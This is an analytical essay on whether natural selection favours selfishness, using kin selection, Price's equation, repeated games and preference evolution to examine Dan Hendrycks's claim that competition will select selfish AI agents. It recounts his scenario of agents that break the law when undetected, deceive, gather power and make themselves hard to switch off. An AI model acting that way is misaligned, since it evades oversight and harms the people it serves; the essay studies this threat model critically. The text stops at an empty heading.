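# Is selfishness the default outcome of selection? Evidence from biology, human cultures and artificial agents

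## What a selfish trait is, and the claim being tested

In natural selection, variants that leave more copies of themselves than others do become more common. Many biologists have held that this process mostly produces selfish traits, which help their bearers at the expense of others. On this basis, some AI researchers predict that the most successful AI systems will also be selfish, whatever their designers intended, because companies and states compete over AI systems and users keep the ones that serve them best and drop the rest.

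Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He accepts that it can produce cooperation in some settings, as in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a setting. His second premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and power-seeking weaken the safety measures that would otherwise let people decide what gets built. Earlier writers also expected machines to evolve. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler described machines as our evolutionary successors and expected them to treat us kindly, because they would depend on us as we depend on livestock. Farmer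 and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial organisms to reproduce and evolve well beyond their original designs.

Hendrycks illustrates how this could happen with a story about firms that give their AI agents goals and side-constraints. A careful firm adds "don't break the law", and a laxer one adds "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught. It may seldom do so, but it outperforms the first agent whenever an undetected breach would help, and competitors copy the more successful design. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents that deceive, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off. Nobody in the story sets out to build a selfish machine, and one developer's good behaviour doesn't help much because somebody else will build the less scrupulous version.

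### When natural selection operates

To say that selection will act on AI systems at all, one needs a definition of selection that doesn't mention genes. The usual one comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
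3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, so that the offspring of successful individuals tend to be successful.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve, and they are easy to meet. Lewontin points out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and that nothing needs to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use, they are already under selection if one divides faster. Even molecules can evolve this way. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. The original RNA and one of the mutants both normally doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant, which was resistant,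 took 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one within 45 minutes.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems fit this scheme because they vary in their goals and planning ability, new versions retain much of the old ones through copying, modification or imitation, and some are adopted far more than others.

Lewontin's three conditions establish that a population will change, but not in which direction. Hendrycks's own example from outside biology is the web browser. Browsers vary, inherit code and features, and spread at different rates, so they meet all three conditions. Internet Explorer lost its dominance, despite Microsoft's efforts to lock users in, because pages broke in it and people found Chrome better. In this case, selection mostly favored usefulness to the user. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that Lewontin's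 conditions establish a distortion of the AI population against human interests, but they support only the premise that selection will operate. The premise that selection yields selfishness needs a separate argument, which first requires a definition of selfishness.

### Four kinds of social trait

Fitness here means the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, compared with its rivals. A trait is social if it affects the fitness of both its bearer (the actor) and somebody else (the recipient). Each effect can be a gain or a loss, which gives four combinations. The biologist William Hamilton introduced this scheme in 1964. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) found that their colleagues were using the same words for different things, and in *Social semantics* they put the scheme in the form that follows.

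| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: a helper in a cooperatively breeding species rears another's young, and the larger group feeds and survives better, the helper included | Selfishness: a male lion kills cubs that a rival fathered, and their mother is sooner ready to bear his own |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: a worker honeybee stings a mammal that threatens the hive, and dies of it | Spite: a sterile soldier larva of the wasp *Copidosoma* kills less related larvae inside the same caterpillar |

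Traits are classified by two rules. The first, used by West and colleagues, is to count effects over a whole lifetime, so an early loss that leads to a larger gain later counts as a benefit. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed, and Hendrycks lists this under altruism. If the fed bats return the favour often enough that the donor gains on balance, it belongs under mutual benefit. The second rule is to count offspring in absolute terms, even though selection depends on how an animal does relative to its rivals. Suppose an act leaves an animal with one fewer offspring and its neighbour with two fewer. The animal has gained relative to its neighbour, but the act is still spiteful because both have lost offspring.

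Spite can mostly be set aside, because clear cases are extraordinarily rare among animals, as *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* shows that selection can favour indiscriminate harm only when it benefits the individual that causes it, which makes such harm selfish rather than spiteful.

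Leaving relatives aside, selection favours the traits in the table's top row, which benefit their bearers. The prediction about AI concerns a column, because it is about whether others will lose. Hendrycks reasons that altruists reduce their own propagation and are therefore at a disadvantage against selfish rivals. That is a good reason to expect few traits from the bottom row, but it doesn't show which of the two top boxes selection will favour. Mutual benefit is as much a product of self-interested selection as lion infanticide is. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a 2024 paper on cooperation in bacteria, makes the point that an action which straightforwardly benefits the agent needs no special explanation. So the premise has to mean that selection favours selfishness (top right) over mutual benefit (top left), at least in the circumstances that matter, and altruism's disadvantage is only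 part of the evidence for that.

West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits a recipient and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Dung beetles benefit from elephant dung, but elephants would produce it anyway, so producing it doesn't count as cooperation. All altruism counts, and so does some mutual benefit. A free rider is an individual that takes the benefits of others' cooperation without contributing a fair share.

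Whether a trait is selfish also depends on who the recipient is. A wolf that hunts with its pack cooperates with the other wolves but not with the elk. Hendrycks explicitly calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans. That definition is reasonable for someone concerned about humans. But he would expect AIs to cooperate with one another, so evidence of cooperation within a species, which is most of the famous evidence, doesn't directly answer him.

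He and his co-authors stretched the word further in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where selfish traits are those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Their examples include an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, and an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Here the gain is influence instead of offspring, and the loss is a job or some control. These losses may be serious, but the definition is broad enough to make the power loom selfish toward hand weavers, and evidence about lions and cuckoos applies to this kind of selfishness only by analogy.

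### Genes, organisms and minds

Much of the confusion over selfishness comes from the phrase "selfish gene", which Richard Dawkins made famous. The phrase is a metaphor for how genes spread. A gene variant becomes more common if its effects, on balance, put more copies of it into the next generation. Every gene that has spread by selection is "selfish" in this sense, including any that make their bearers kind. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers of biology call genes replicators, because they are copied, and organisms vehicles or interactors, because they interact with the environment and survive or die in it. An organism is selfish if it raises its own fitness while lowering that of others, as in the table, whereas a mind is selfish in the everyday sense if it cares only about itself.

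A sterile worker ant shows how much the first two can differ. She forages, defends the nest and tends larvae, but never has offspring. A gene variant that leads to such a life can still spread because the colony is one large family, and the worker's siblings include the future queens and males that will breed. These siblings are likely to carry the same variant, though it has its effect only in larvae that grow up as workers. When the worker's labour lets the queen raise more of these breeding siblings, they pass the variant to the next generation. Hamilton worked out how closely related the animals must be for a given loss to the helper and benefit to its relatives. So "selfish" genes can produce an extremely altruistic animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* gives the same explanation for honeybees, including their fatal sting.

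A gene can also gain at the expense of the organism that carries it. Lewontin discusses gene variants in the house mouse that get into more than their share of a male's sperm, although mice with two copies die or are sterile. It would be odd to call a mouse selfish for carrying such a gene.

A trait's effects can also differ from the motives behind it. The lancet liver fluke, one of Hendrycks's examples, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both ant and parasite. The fluke is selfish in its effects but needs no motive. Conversely, a gene can spread by building a mind with real concern for others, if that concern tended to help relatives or partners who would help in return in the circumstances where the mind evolved. The concern may then persist in other circumstances. A person who sends money to a children's charity abroad gains no offspring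 by it, and the Stanford entry suggests that the impulse may be left over from a time when nearly everyone within reach was kin or a likely partner. This is a hypothesis, since the history is hard to check. A thoroughly self-centred person may also cooperate consistently because they benefit from it.

Hendrycks says more than once that selfish behaviour doesn't require selfish intent. Yet in his introduction he goes from claiming that the most influential AIs will be selfish to claiming that they will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". Selection alone doesn't justify this step from behaviour to motivation, because agents with quite different dispositions can have the same record of success. How an agent treats people when it could gain by harming them depends on its disposition, which is its stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations.

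### Three meanings of "default"

To say that selfishness is the default outcome of selection could mean at least three things.

It could be a claim about a baseline, meaning what selection yields when no special condition holds. The mathematician Martin Nowak takes this view in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), which describes a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else, and free riders give up nothing. Suppose 51 of 101 individuals are cooperators, and each gives up 1 so that another gains 3. By Nowak's formula, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.5, because half of the others are cooperators and it still gives up 1. A free rider's is 1.53. Free riders therefore leave more offspring, and the cooperators die out. Everyone then gets a payoff of 0, although everyone would get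 2 in a population of cooperators. Nowak concludes that selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism is at work.

This is the right baseline for starting the calculation, but few real populations match it. Nowak himself says that real populations are not well mixed, and that cooperation occurs at many levels of life, from genes within genomes to human societies.

"Default" could also mean the most common kind of trait in nature. If the mechanisms that support cooperation are widespread, selfishness could be the baseline that selection produces without them and still be less common than cooperation. Frequency is also hard to measure because it depends on what one counts. A lion that kills cubs is acting selfishly, but the cells in its body cooperate almost perfectly.

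Or the claim could be about stability, meaning what a population returns to after a disturbance. Suppose that everyone cooperates and a few free riders appear. If the free riders do better than the cooperators, free riding spreads. If they do worse, for instance because the others punish them, the population goes back to cooperating. But under the same rules, a lone cooperator among free riders may also do badly. If so, the population has two stable states, and there is no single default because the state it returns to depends on where it was before the disturbance.

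Hendrycks draws on all three. On frequency, he cites Dawkins for the view that instances of altruism in nature are limited. On stability, he borrows the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of altruists doesn't last once selfish individuals begin to exploit it. His argument relies mainly on the baseline, because he goes through the known routes to cooperation and argues that most of them will fail between humans and AIs.

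The three claims also carry over to AI in different ways. A count of selfish traits in nature is informative about AI only to the extent that AI development resembles the typical natural setting. The baseline applies to anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, but only where no mechanism for cooperation is operating, so applying it to AI requires knowing which mechanisms are present. Stability matters most once people have got AI systems to cooperate with them, because it then determines whether that cooperation survives the first free rider among AI lineages (lines of systems descended from one another by copying, fine-tuning or distillation).

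## Mathematical theory of when selfish traits spread

The case for selfishness as the default is strongest in the well-mixed population described earlier, where free riders drive out cooperators. Its members face a one-shot social dilemma, in which helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. Both are counted in offspring, and b is larger than c. Nowak gives these payoffs for the individual named on the left:

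| | Partner cooperates | Partner free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | b − c | −c |
| **Free rider** | b | 0 |

The free rider does better by c in both columns. If partners meet at random in a large population where a share x cooperates, a cooperator can expect bx − c and a free rider bx. Both expect the same benefit, bx, because they are equally likely to meet a cooperator. The free rider's advantage is therefore c for any values of b and x.

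This is a theorem, so no evidence about animals or machines can refute it. But it assumes that partners meet at random, meet only once, and know nothing about each other. Much of the theory of social evolution consists of dropping one of these assumptions and redoing the calculation.

### Selection within and between groups

Suppose that individuals live in groups and that help reaches only the helper's own group. Altruists still do worse than the free riders beside them, but a group with many altruists may grow faster than a group with few. The geneticist George Price found an equation that adds up the two effects. For groups of equal size it reads:

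W̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(Wᵢ × Δpᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of altruists in group i, Wᵢ is the average number of offspring per member of that group, and Δpᵢ is the change in the group's share of altruists over one generation. A bar marks the average for the whole population, and E means an average over groups. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when groups with a higher share of altruists tend to have more offspring per member. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the first term as selection between groups and the second as selection within them.

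In a simple example, two groups have 100 members each. Altruists make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the rest are free riders. In a group with a share p of altruists, each free rider leaves 2 + 5p offspring and each altruist leaves one fewer. In the first group, the 20 free riders leave 6 offspring each and the 80 altruists leave 5 each, so 400 of the 520 offspring are altruists, or 76.9%. In the second, the free riders leave 3 each and the altruists 2 each, so 40 of the 280 offspring are altruists, or 14.3%. The share of altruists has fallen in both groups. But across the two groups combined, it has risen from 50% to 55% (440 of 800 offspring), because the first group produced nearly twice as many offspring as the second.

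Price's equation splits this result into selection between groups and selection within them. The group averages are 5.2 and 2.8 offspring, 1.2 above and below the overall average of 4, and the shares of altruists are 0.3 above and below their average. The covariance between the two is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 4 gives a gain of 9 percentage points from selection between groups. Within each group, Wᵢ × Δpᵢ is −0.16, and dividing by 4 gives a loss of 4 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for groups that start at 60% and 40%.

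| | Groups at 80% and 20% | Groups at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists among each group's offspring | 76.9% and 14.3% | 54.5% and 33.3% |
| Average offspring per member | 5.2 and 2.8 | 4.4 and 3.6 |
| Selection between groups | +9 points | +1 point |
| Selection within groups | −4 points | −6 points |
| Altruists overall | 50% → 55% | 50% → 45% |

The altruists behave identically in the two cases and give up the same amount of fitness to help others. The cases differ only in how unevenly the altruists are spread across the groups, and the break-even point is a split of about 72% to 28%. A later section describes an experiment that found the same effect in bacteria.

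Chance alone would almost never produce groups this uneven. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population that is half altruists, the share of altruists in each group typically differs from 50% by only about 5 percentage points, and altruism declines. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) notes that in models with randomly formed groups, the outcome depends on whether an altruist benefits from her own altruism. In the example, she gives up one offspring and gets back only 0.05, which is her one-hundredth share of the 5 offspring she adds to the group.

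The gain is also temporary unless the groups break up and re-form. If the two groups stayed separate and kept growing by the same rule, the altruists' share of the total would reach about 62% in the third generation and then fall towards zero, because most individuals would by then belong to the first group, where free riders keep increasing their share.

### Hamilton's rule

The example turns on how much likelier an altruist is than a free rider to be among altruists. Call the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist *a*, and the chance that a free rider's partner is an altruist *f*. Let W₀ be the number of offspring that an individual leaves if it neither gives nor gets help. Altruists then leave W₀ − c + ba on average, and free riders leave W₀ + bf. Altruists do better if b(a − f) > c. The difference a − f is the relatedness, r, so the condition is

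rb > c

which is Hamilton's rule. In the one-shot dilemma with random partners, a equals f, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough.

Family ties are the best-known source of relatedness. Half the time, a full sibling has inherited the same copy of a gene from the same parent. Otherwise, the sibling is no more likely to be an altruist than anyone else. If a share x of the population are altruists, an altruist's sibling is an altruist with probability ½ + ½x, and a free rider's sibling is an altruist with probability ½x. The difference between these probabilities is r, so r is ½ for full siblings. For first cousins, it is ⅛. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the copies of his genes saved would, on average, equal the copies lost.

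The rule also gives the right answers for the two groups. When the groups are 80% and 20% altruists, a randomly chosen member of an altruist's group (including the altruist itself) is an altruist 68% of the time, compared with 32% for a free rider's group. The difference, 0.36, is r, so rb is 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1. When the groups are 60% and 40% altruists, r is only 0.04 and rb is 0.2, which is below the cost. The group members don't need to be related, because r measures assortment from any source.

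### When relatives compete

Many organisms stay near their birthplace, so their neighbours tend to be relatives. Helping neighbours therefore tends to help relatives, even in species that can't recognise kin, but those relatives also compete with one another for space and food. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) calculates how these two effects on the evolution of altruism balance in a population divided into patches, each with room for N breeding females. An altruist gives up c offspring and provides b extra offspring, spread evenly over all the females on her patch, herself included. Each young female then stays with probability s or leaves for a distant patch, and the residents and newcomers on each patch compete for its N places.

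In the simplest case, asexual reproduction, the altruistic trait spreads if

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0

where R is the altruist's average relatedness to young born on her patch. The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third is the effect of crowding. Of the b − c additional young, a fraction s stay and take places from others, and a fraction s of those others were born on the patch and so are related to the altruist by R.

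R itself depends on s and N. Two young from the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born there, which has probability s². So R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R. When Taylor put this into the condition above, R and s both cancelled, leaving

b/N > c

The altruist's own share of the benefit is b/N, so altruism spreads only if she herself profits from the act, just as if her neighbours were unrelated to her. Suppose there are 10 females to a patch, 90% of the young stay, b is 5 and c is 1. R is then about 0.37 and bR is 1.85, which is more than c, so altruism would spread under Hamilton's rule without the crowding term. With that term, the total is −0.35, so altruism dies out.

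In the example with two groups of 100, altruists gained because the more altruistic group could send 520 offspring into the next generation and the other group 280. If each group instead has room for only 100, both contribute equally however many offspring they produce, and altruists fall from 50% to 45.6%.

Taylor's cancellation is exact only under the assumptions listed in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*: infinitely many patches, a fixed number of places on each, and individuals that disperse independently with the same fixed probability. Whitlock (2011) finds that altruism can evolve when the effective number of breeders is smaller than the actual number, which is common in nature. Taylor shows that altruism can also pay if the young help one another just before they disperse, since the extra survivors then compete mostly with unrelated individuals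 elsewhere. Hamilton's rule still holds, according to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), if relatedness is measured against an individual's local competitors. Living among relatives therefore doesn't favour altruism if the competitors are equally close relatives.

### Whether kin selection and group selection are the same accounting

Biologists have argued for decades over whether Hamilton's rule (kin selection) and the split into group terms (group selection, or multilevel selection) describe two processes or one. The algebra favours one. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* uses the fact that rb − c can be rewritten as

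(b − c)r − c(1 − r)

where the first part is selection between groups and the second is selection within them. For the groups at 80% and 20% the parts are 1.44 and −0.64. Converted to changes in the share of altruists, they are the 9 points gained and 4 points lost.

According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists consider kin selection and multilevel selection formally equivalent, though the number of dissenters has grown. The best argument for equivalence is that both approaches divide up the same total evolutionary change, and both require altruists to interact with each other often enough for altruism to spread. An increase in altruists therefore can't be evidence for one theory over the other. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes the difference as one of perspective rather than underlying process.

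Defenders of group selection as a separate process reply that equal totals can have different causes. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* accepts that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent but holds that they give different causal interpretations. *The role of the ecological scaffold* also notes that group fitness can mean either the average fitness of a group's members, as in the example above, or the group's ability to reproduce as a group. A group could raise many members and still found few new groups. Hamilton's rule counts the offspring of individuals, so it doesn't directly describe selection for founding new groups.

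However, the between-group term in Price's equation can be positive even when group membership has no effect on reproduction. Suppose a trait gives its bearer one extra offspring and affects nobody else. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size have the trait, the first group will have more offspring on average, and 36% of the trait's increase will count as selection between groups.

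Hamilton's rule has a similar weakness. Its defenders can make it hold in every case by defining b and c as the slopes from a linear regression of offspring number on an individual's own tendency to help and its partner's. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that this yields no new predictions, because the researcher must already know whether the trait increased before calculating b and c, and that the slopes explain little about why it increased when effects aren't linear. (Allen, Nowak and others made the first point in 2017.) van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, demonstrates the problem by simulating a non-social trait. Fitness depended only on the square of the trait, so the true linear effect was zero, but a linear regression estimated it at 0.984. Price's equation remained an exact identity with that number in it, even though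 it misdescribed the population.

Van Veelen's remedy is a family of rules with extra terms for nonlinear or interacting effects. Researchers choose among them using ordinary statistical tests. This seems the right standard for applying Hamilton's rule to data, but it does little to revive the case for group selection as an independent force. In models like the two-group example, where effects on fitness simply add up and group fitness is the average of the members' fitness, altruism that fails Hamilton's rule also fails the group calculation.

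### Five routes to cooperation

Nowak nevertheless counts kin selection and group selection separately, among five mechanisms that can favour cooperation. Each requires the benefit-to-cost ratio to exceed some threshold:

| Route | Condition | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | r: relatedness |
| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | w: probability that the same two individuals meet again |
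| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | q: probability of knowing another individual's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k: average number of neighbours |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: largest possible group size; m: number of groups |

The first condition is Hamilton's rule. For direct reciprocity, suppose that cooperators play tit for tat, helping at first and then copying their partner's last move. A pair meets 1/(1 − w) times on average, so two cooperators earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A free rider gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperators earn more with each other than a free rider earns with them if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c.

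Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. Cooperators help everyone except known free riders. Each act of help gives the recipient b and reduces the helper's payoff by c. If q is the probability that a free rider's reputation is known, a free rider among cooperators gets b(1 − q), while cooperators among themselves get b − c. Cooperators therefore do better than the free rider if qb > c.

In the network model, each individual interacts only with its k neighbours, and a cooperator loses c for each neighbour it helps, while that neighbour gains b. Cooperators tend to form clusters. Nowak shows that the effect of this clustering is equivalent to a transfer H from the free rider to the cooperator whenever the two meet, where H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]. The transfer exceeds c exactly when b/c > k. Having few neighbours favours cooperation, since a network in which everyone has many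 neighbours resembles a well-mixed population.

In the group model, individuals reproduce within their groups. A group that reaches n members can split, and when it does, another group dies out, so the number of groups, m, stays constant. Free riders' advantage within groups, c, is weighted by n, and cooperative groups' advantage over other groups, b − c, is weighted by m. Selection favors cooperation if (b − c)m > cn, which is equivalent to the condition in the table. Nowak derives this for weak selection and rare splitting. With ten groups of at most ten members, the benefit, b, must be more than twice the cost, c.

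When the condition for kin selection, networks or groups holds, cooperators can spread even from very low numbers. Reciprocity, which counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism, has more trouble spreading when rare. When the condition for direct reciprocity holds, a population of tit-for-tat players can resist free riders, but a population of free riders can also resist a lone tit-for-tat player, which loses c in the first round with each opponent and gets nothing back.

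The size of that obstacle depends on how often partners meet. If b is 3 and c is 1, tit for tat can resist free riders once w exceeds ⅓. If w is 0.9, so that partners meet ten times on average, tit for tat spreads from any starting share above one in eighteen. A small cluster of reciprocators could reach that share locally, so relatedness or a network may help reciprocity get started.

### Repeated games

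Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Each entry was a program for playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players face the dilemma many times. In each round, both players got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got 0 and the other got 5. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second 63, and tit for tat won both. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, since it never defects first, but it won the tournaments by getting more cooperation from more opponents.

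In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program with similar behaviour won 31%. The leading programs cooperated in 80 to 95% of their moves. But the original set of entries was especially favourable to tit for tat, and several lesser-known entries did well once the researchers added new opponents or random errors.

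Tit for tat is vulnerable to errors, because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. A more forgiving version cooperates with probability 1 − c/b after its partner defects. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move did well and otherwise switches.

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can extort its opponent, whereas earlier work had seemed to show that nice, forgiving strategies prosper. The paper considers players that remember only the previous round, so a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. By choosing these probabilities suitably, a player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortioner can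 ensure, for instance, that its score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as the opponent's does. One strategy that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, ½ after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection.

The opponent can raise its score only by cooperating more, and this raises the extortioner's score three times as fast. If the opponent cooperates fully, it gets 1.91 points per round and the extortioner gets 3.73, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. In Press and Dyson's simulations, opponents that improved their scores in small steps always ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner. A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate in order to get a better deal, although this lowers both players' scores.

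Some evidence suggests that extortion works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired human subjects with computer players. The extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. That knowledge may have mattered because there is little point in holding out against a program that won't change its strategy, though other explanations are possible.

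But success against one opponent doesn't ensure success in a population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies they call generous. These ensure that either both players get the full payoff for mutual cooperation, or the generous player falls further short of it than its opponent does. A generous player therefore never outscores its opponent, and one might expect extortioners to drive it out.

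Stewart and Plotkin's formulas show how a generous player can lose every match to an extortioner and still have the higher average payoff in any large population of the two. Suppose cooperation gives the other player a benefit b of 3 at a cost c of 1, so that mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth nothing. Take an extortioner whose surplus over mutual defection is three times its opponent's, and a generous player whose opponent falls short of the mutual cooperation payoff by 0.6 times as much as it does. Against a generous opponent, a generous player earns 2 and an extortioner earns 1. Against an extortioner, a generous player earns ⅓ and another extortioner earns nothing. Generosity therefore earns more than extortion against either type of opponent.

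A successful strategy can be only so generous. A strategy is robust if selection doesn't favour any mutant that might replace it. Under weak selection, a generous strategy of this type is robust in a population of N players if its opponent's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times its own. This factor is about half for a large population and four fifths for a population of three. When Stewart and Plotkin let strategies evolve over the full range of the four probabilities, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Extortion did well in very small populations, because a player there gains more from beating its few rivals than from cooperating with others that use its strategy.

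In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that extortion also does particularly well when two separate populations evolve against each other, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, and that it benefits the side that evolves more slowly. Within one large population, extortioners can help cooperation get started but don't last. People and AI systems are also two populations, so the two-population case is more relevant to Hendrycks's prediction. The model gives the advantage to the slower side, presumably people, but it is much too simple to be reassuring.

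All of these results hold the payoffs fixed. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets them evolve along with the strategies. Mutations could raise both the benefit and the cost of an individual's cooperation. The simulations began with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and the benefit rose by 1.25 for each increase of 1 in the cost. Cooperative populations favoured such mutations at first, because they made mutual cooperation more rewarding. If the cost rises to 7, for example, the benefit is 10.5 and mutual cooperation yields 3.5 instead of 2. But the benefit is then only 1.5 times the cost, down from 3 times, and a cooperator loses far more to a free rider. As this ratio falls, fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting ones are robust. Defection took over in the simulations, and average payoffs often declined even though the potential payoff from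 mutual cooperation had risen.

Whether the collapse occurs depends on which mutations are available. Cooperation remained stable when benefits could rise without costs, and it became more common when costs rose faster than benefits. In another version, an exploited cooperator could evolve to recover part of its losses. The game then stopped being a Prisoner's Dilemma and became one in which players took turns cooperating and defecting.

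### Conditions and frequencies

Theory can therefore predict when selfish traits will spread, but not how often they do. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, the same equations predict free riding at a relatedness of 0.3 and altruism at 0.4. They don't determine how many populations fall on each side of the threshold between the two. Even figures that look like frequencies, such as the time that simulated populations spend near generous strategies, depend on the modellers' choices. Stewart and Plotkin drew their mutant strategies evenly from all possible ones, and nothing suggests that mutations in nature are distributed this way.

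Free riders win the one-shot dilemma only if partners are matched at random and meet once, just as altruism spreads among siblings only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Testing the claim that natural selection usually produces selfishness therefore requires measuring relatedness, repeated contact, reputation, and costs and benefits in real populations. Testing Hendrycks's narrower claim, that the routes to cooperation will mostly fail between people and AI systems, requires the same measurements for AI. With these measurements, the models would predict only behaviour, because their strategies are inherited rules with no motives behind them. Predicting motives requires models in which preferences evolve.

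## Models of how motives evolve

A helpful act can come from care, habit or calculation. Three shopkeepers might all give correct change, one because she wants to treat her customers fairly, one out of habit, and one because he has worked out that a reputation for cheating would cost him more than he could gain. As long as all their customers are regulars, the three behave the same way. Then a tourist who will never return pays with a large banknote, mistaking it for a small one. The caring shopkeeper points out the mistake, the calculating one doesn't, and the habitual one could do either.

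A theory of behaviour can predict how the three will treat their regulars, but not how they will treat the tourist. Hendrycks's forecast is about the motives of AI systems, so it needs more than a theory of behaviour.

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, to study how motives evolve. Agents inherit preferences instead of strategies, and choose whatever they expect to satisfy those preferences best. The result gives each agent a material payoff, counted in offspring or imitators, and preferences become more common if the agents who hold them earn more than others. An agent has selfish preferences if it cares only about its own material payoff. Such an agent aims at exactly what selection rewards, but it can still lose if other agents respond to what it wants.

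### When agents can see each other's preferences

Suppose one person proposes how to split 10 units with another, who can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A selfish responder will accept 1 unit, because 1 is more than 0, and a proposer who knows this will offer 1. If the responder instead hates unfair splits and would reject anything below 4, the same proposer, knowing this, will offer 4. She earns more than the selfish responder although she cares less about her material payoff. Güth and Yaari used this kind of reasoning to explain why people reciprocate.

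The advantage depends on the proposer knowing whom he is dealing with. If he can't tell responders apart and nearly all of them are selfish, he offers everyone 1. The rare responder who hates unfairness turns it down and gets nothing. Visibility can also favour aggressive preferences. Someone known to like fighting may win disputes because others give way.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, used a general model with random matching to show that if agents can see each other's preferences, a stable population must be efficient. This means that no other strategy would earn its members more if they all used it. To see why, suppose that two partners get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population where everyone chooses A, mutants could choose A with the residents and B with one another. They would earn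 1 with residents, as the residents do, and 2 with one another, so they would spread.

If preferences are hidden, the mutants can't recognise one another, so a rare mutant that chooses B will nearly always meet someone who chooses A and get nothing. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when preferences are hidden, a stable population must be in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can raise their material payoff by changing only their own behaviour. Everyone choosing A is such an equilibrium, and so is everyone free riding in the one-shot dilemma.

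Even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can destabilize the population that chooses A. Mutants can choose B when they see for certain that they have met their own kind and A otherwise, so they lose nothing the rest of the time. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal about a partner's preferences is almost uninformative, populations like the one that chooses A remain stable however often the signal comes. A mutant that acted on such a signal would usually choose B with a partner of a different kind.

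### When preferences are hidden

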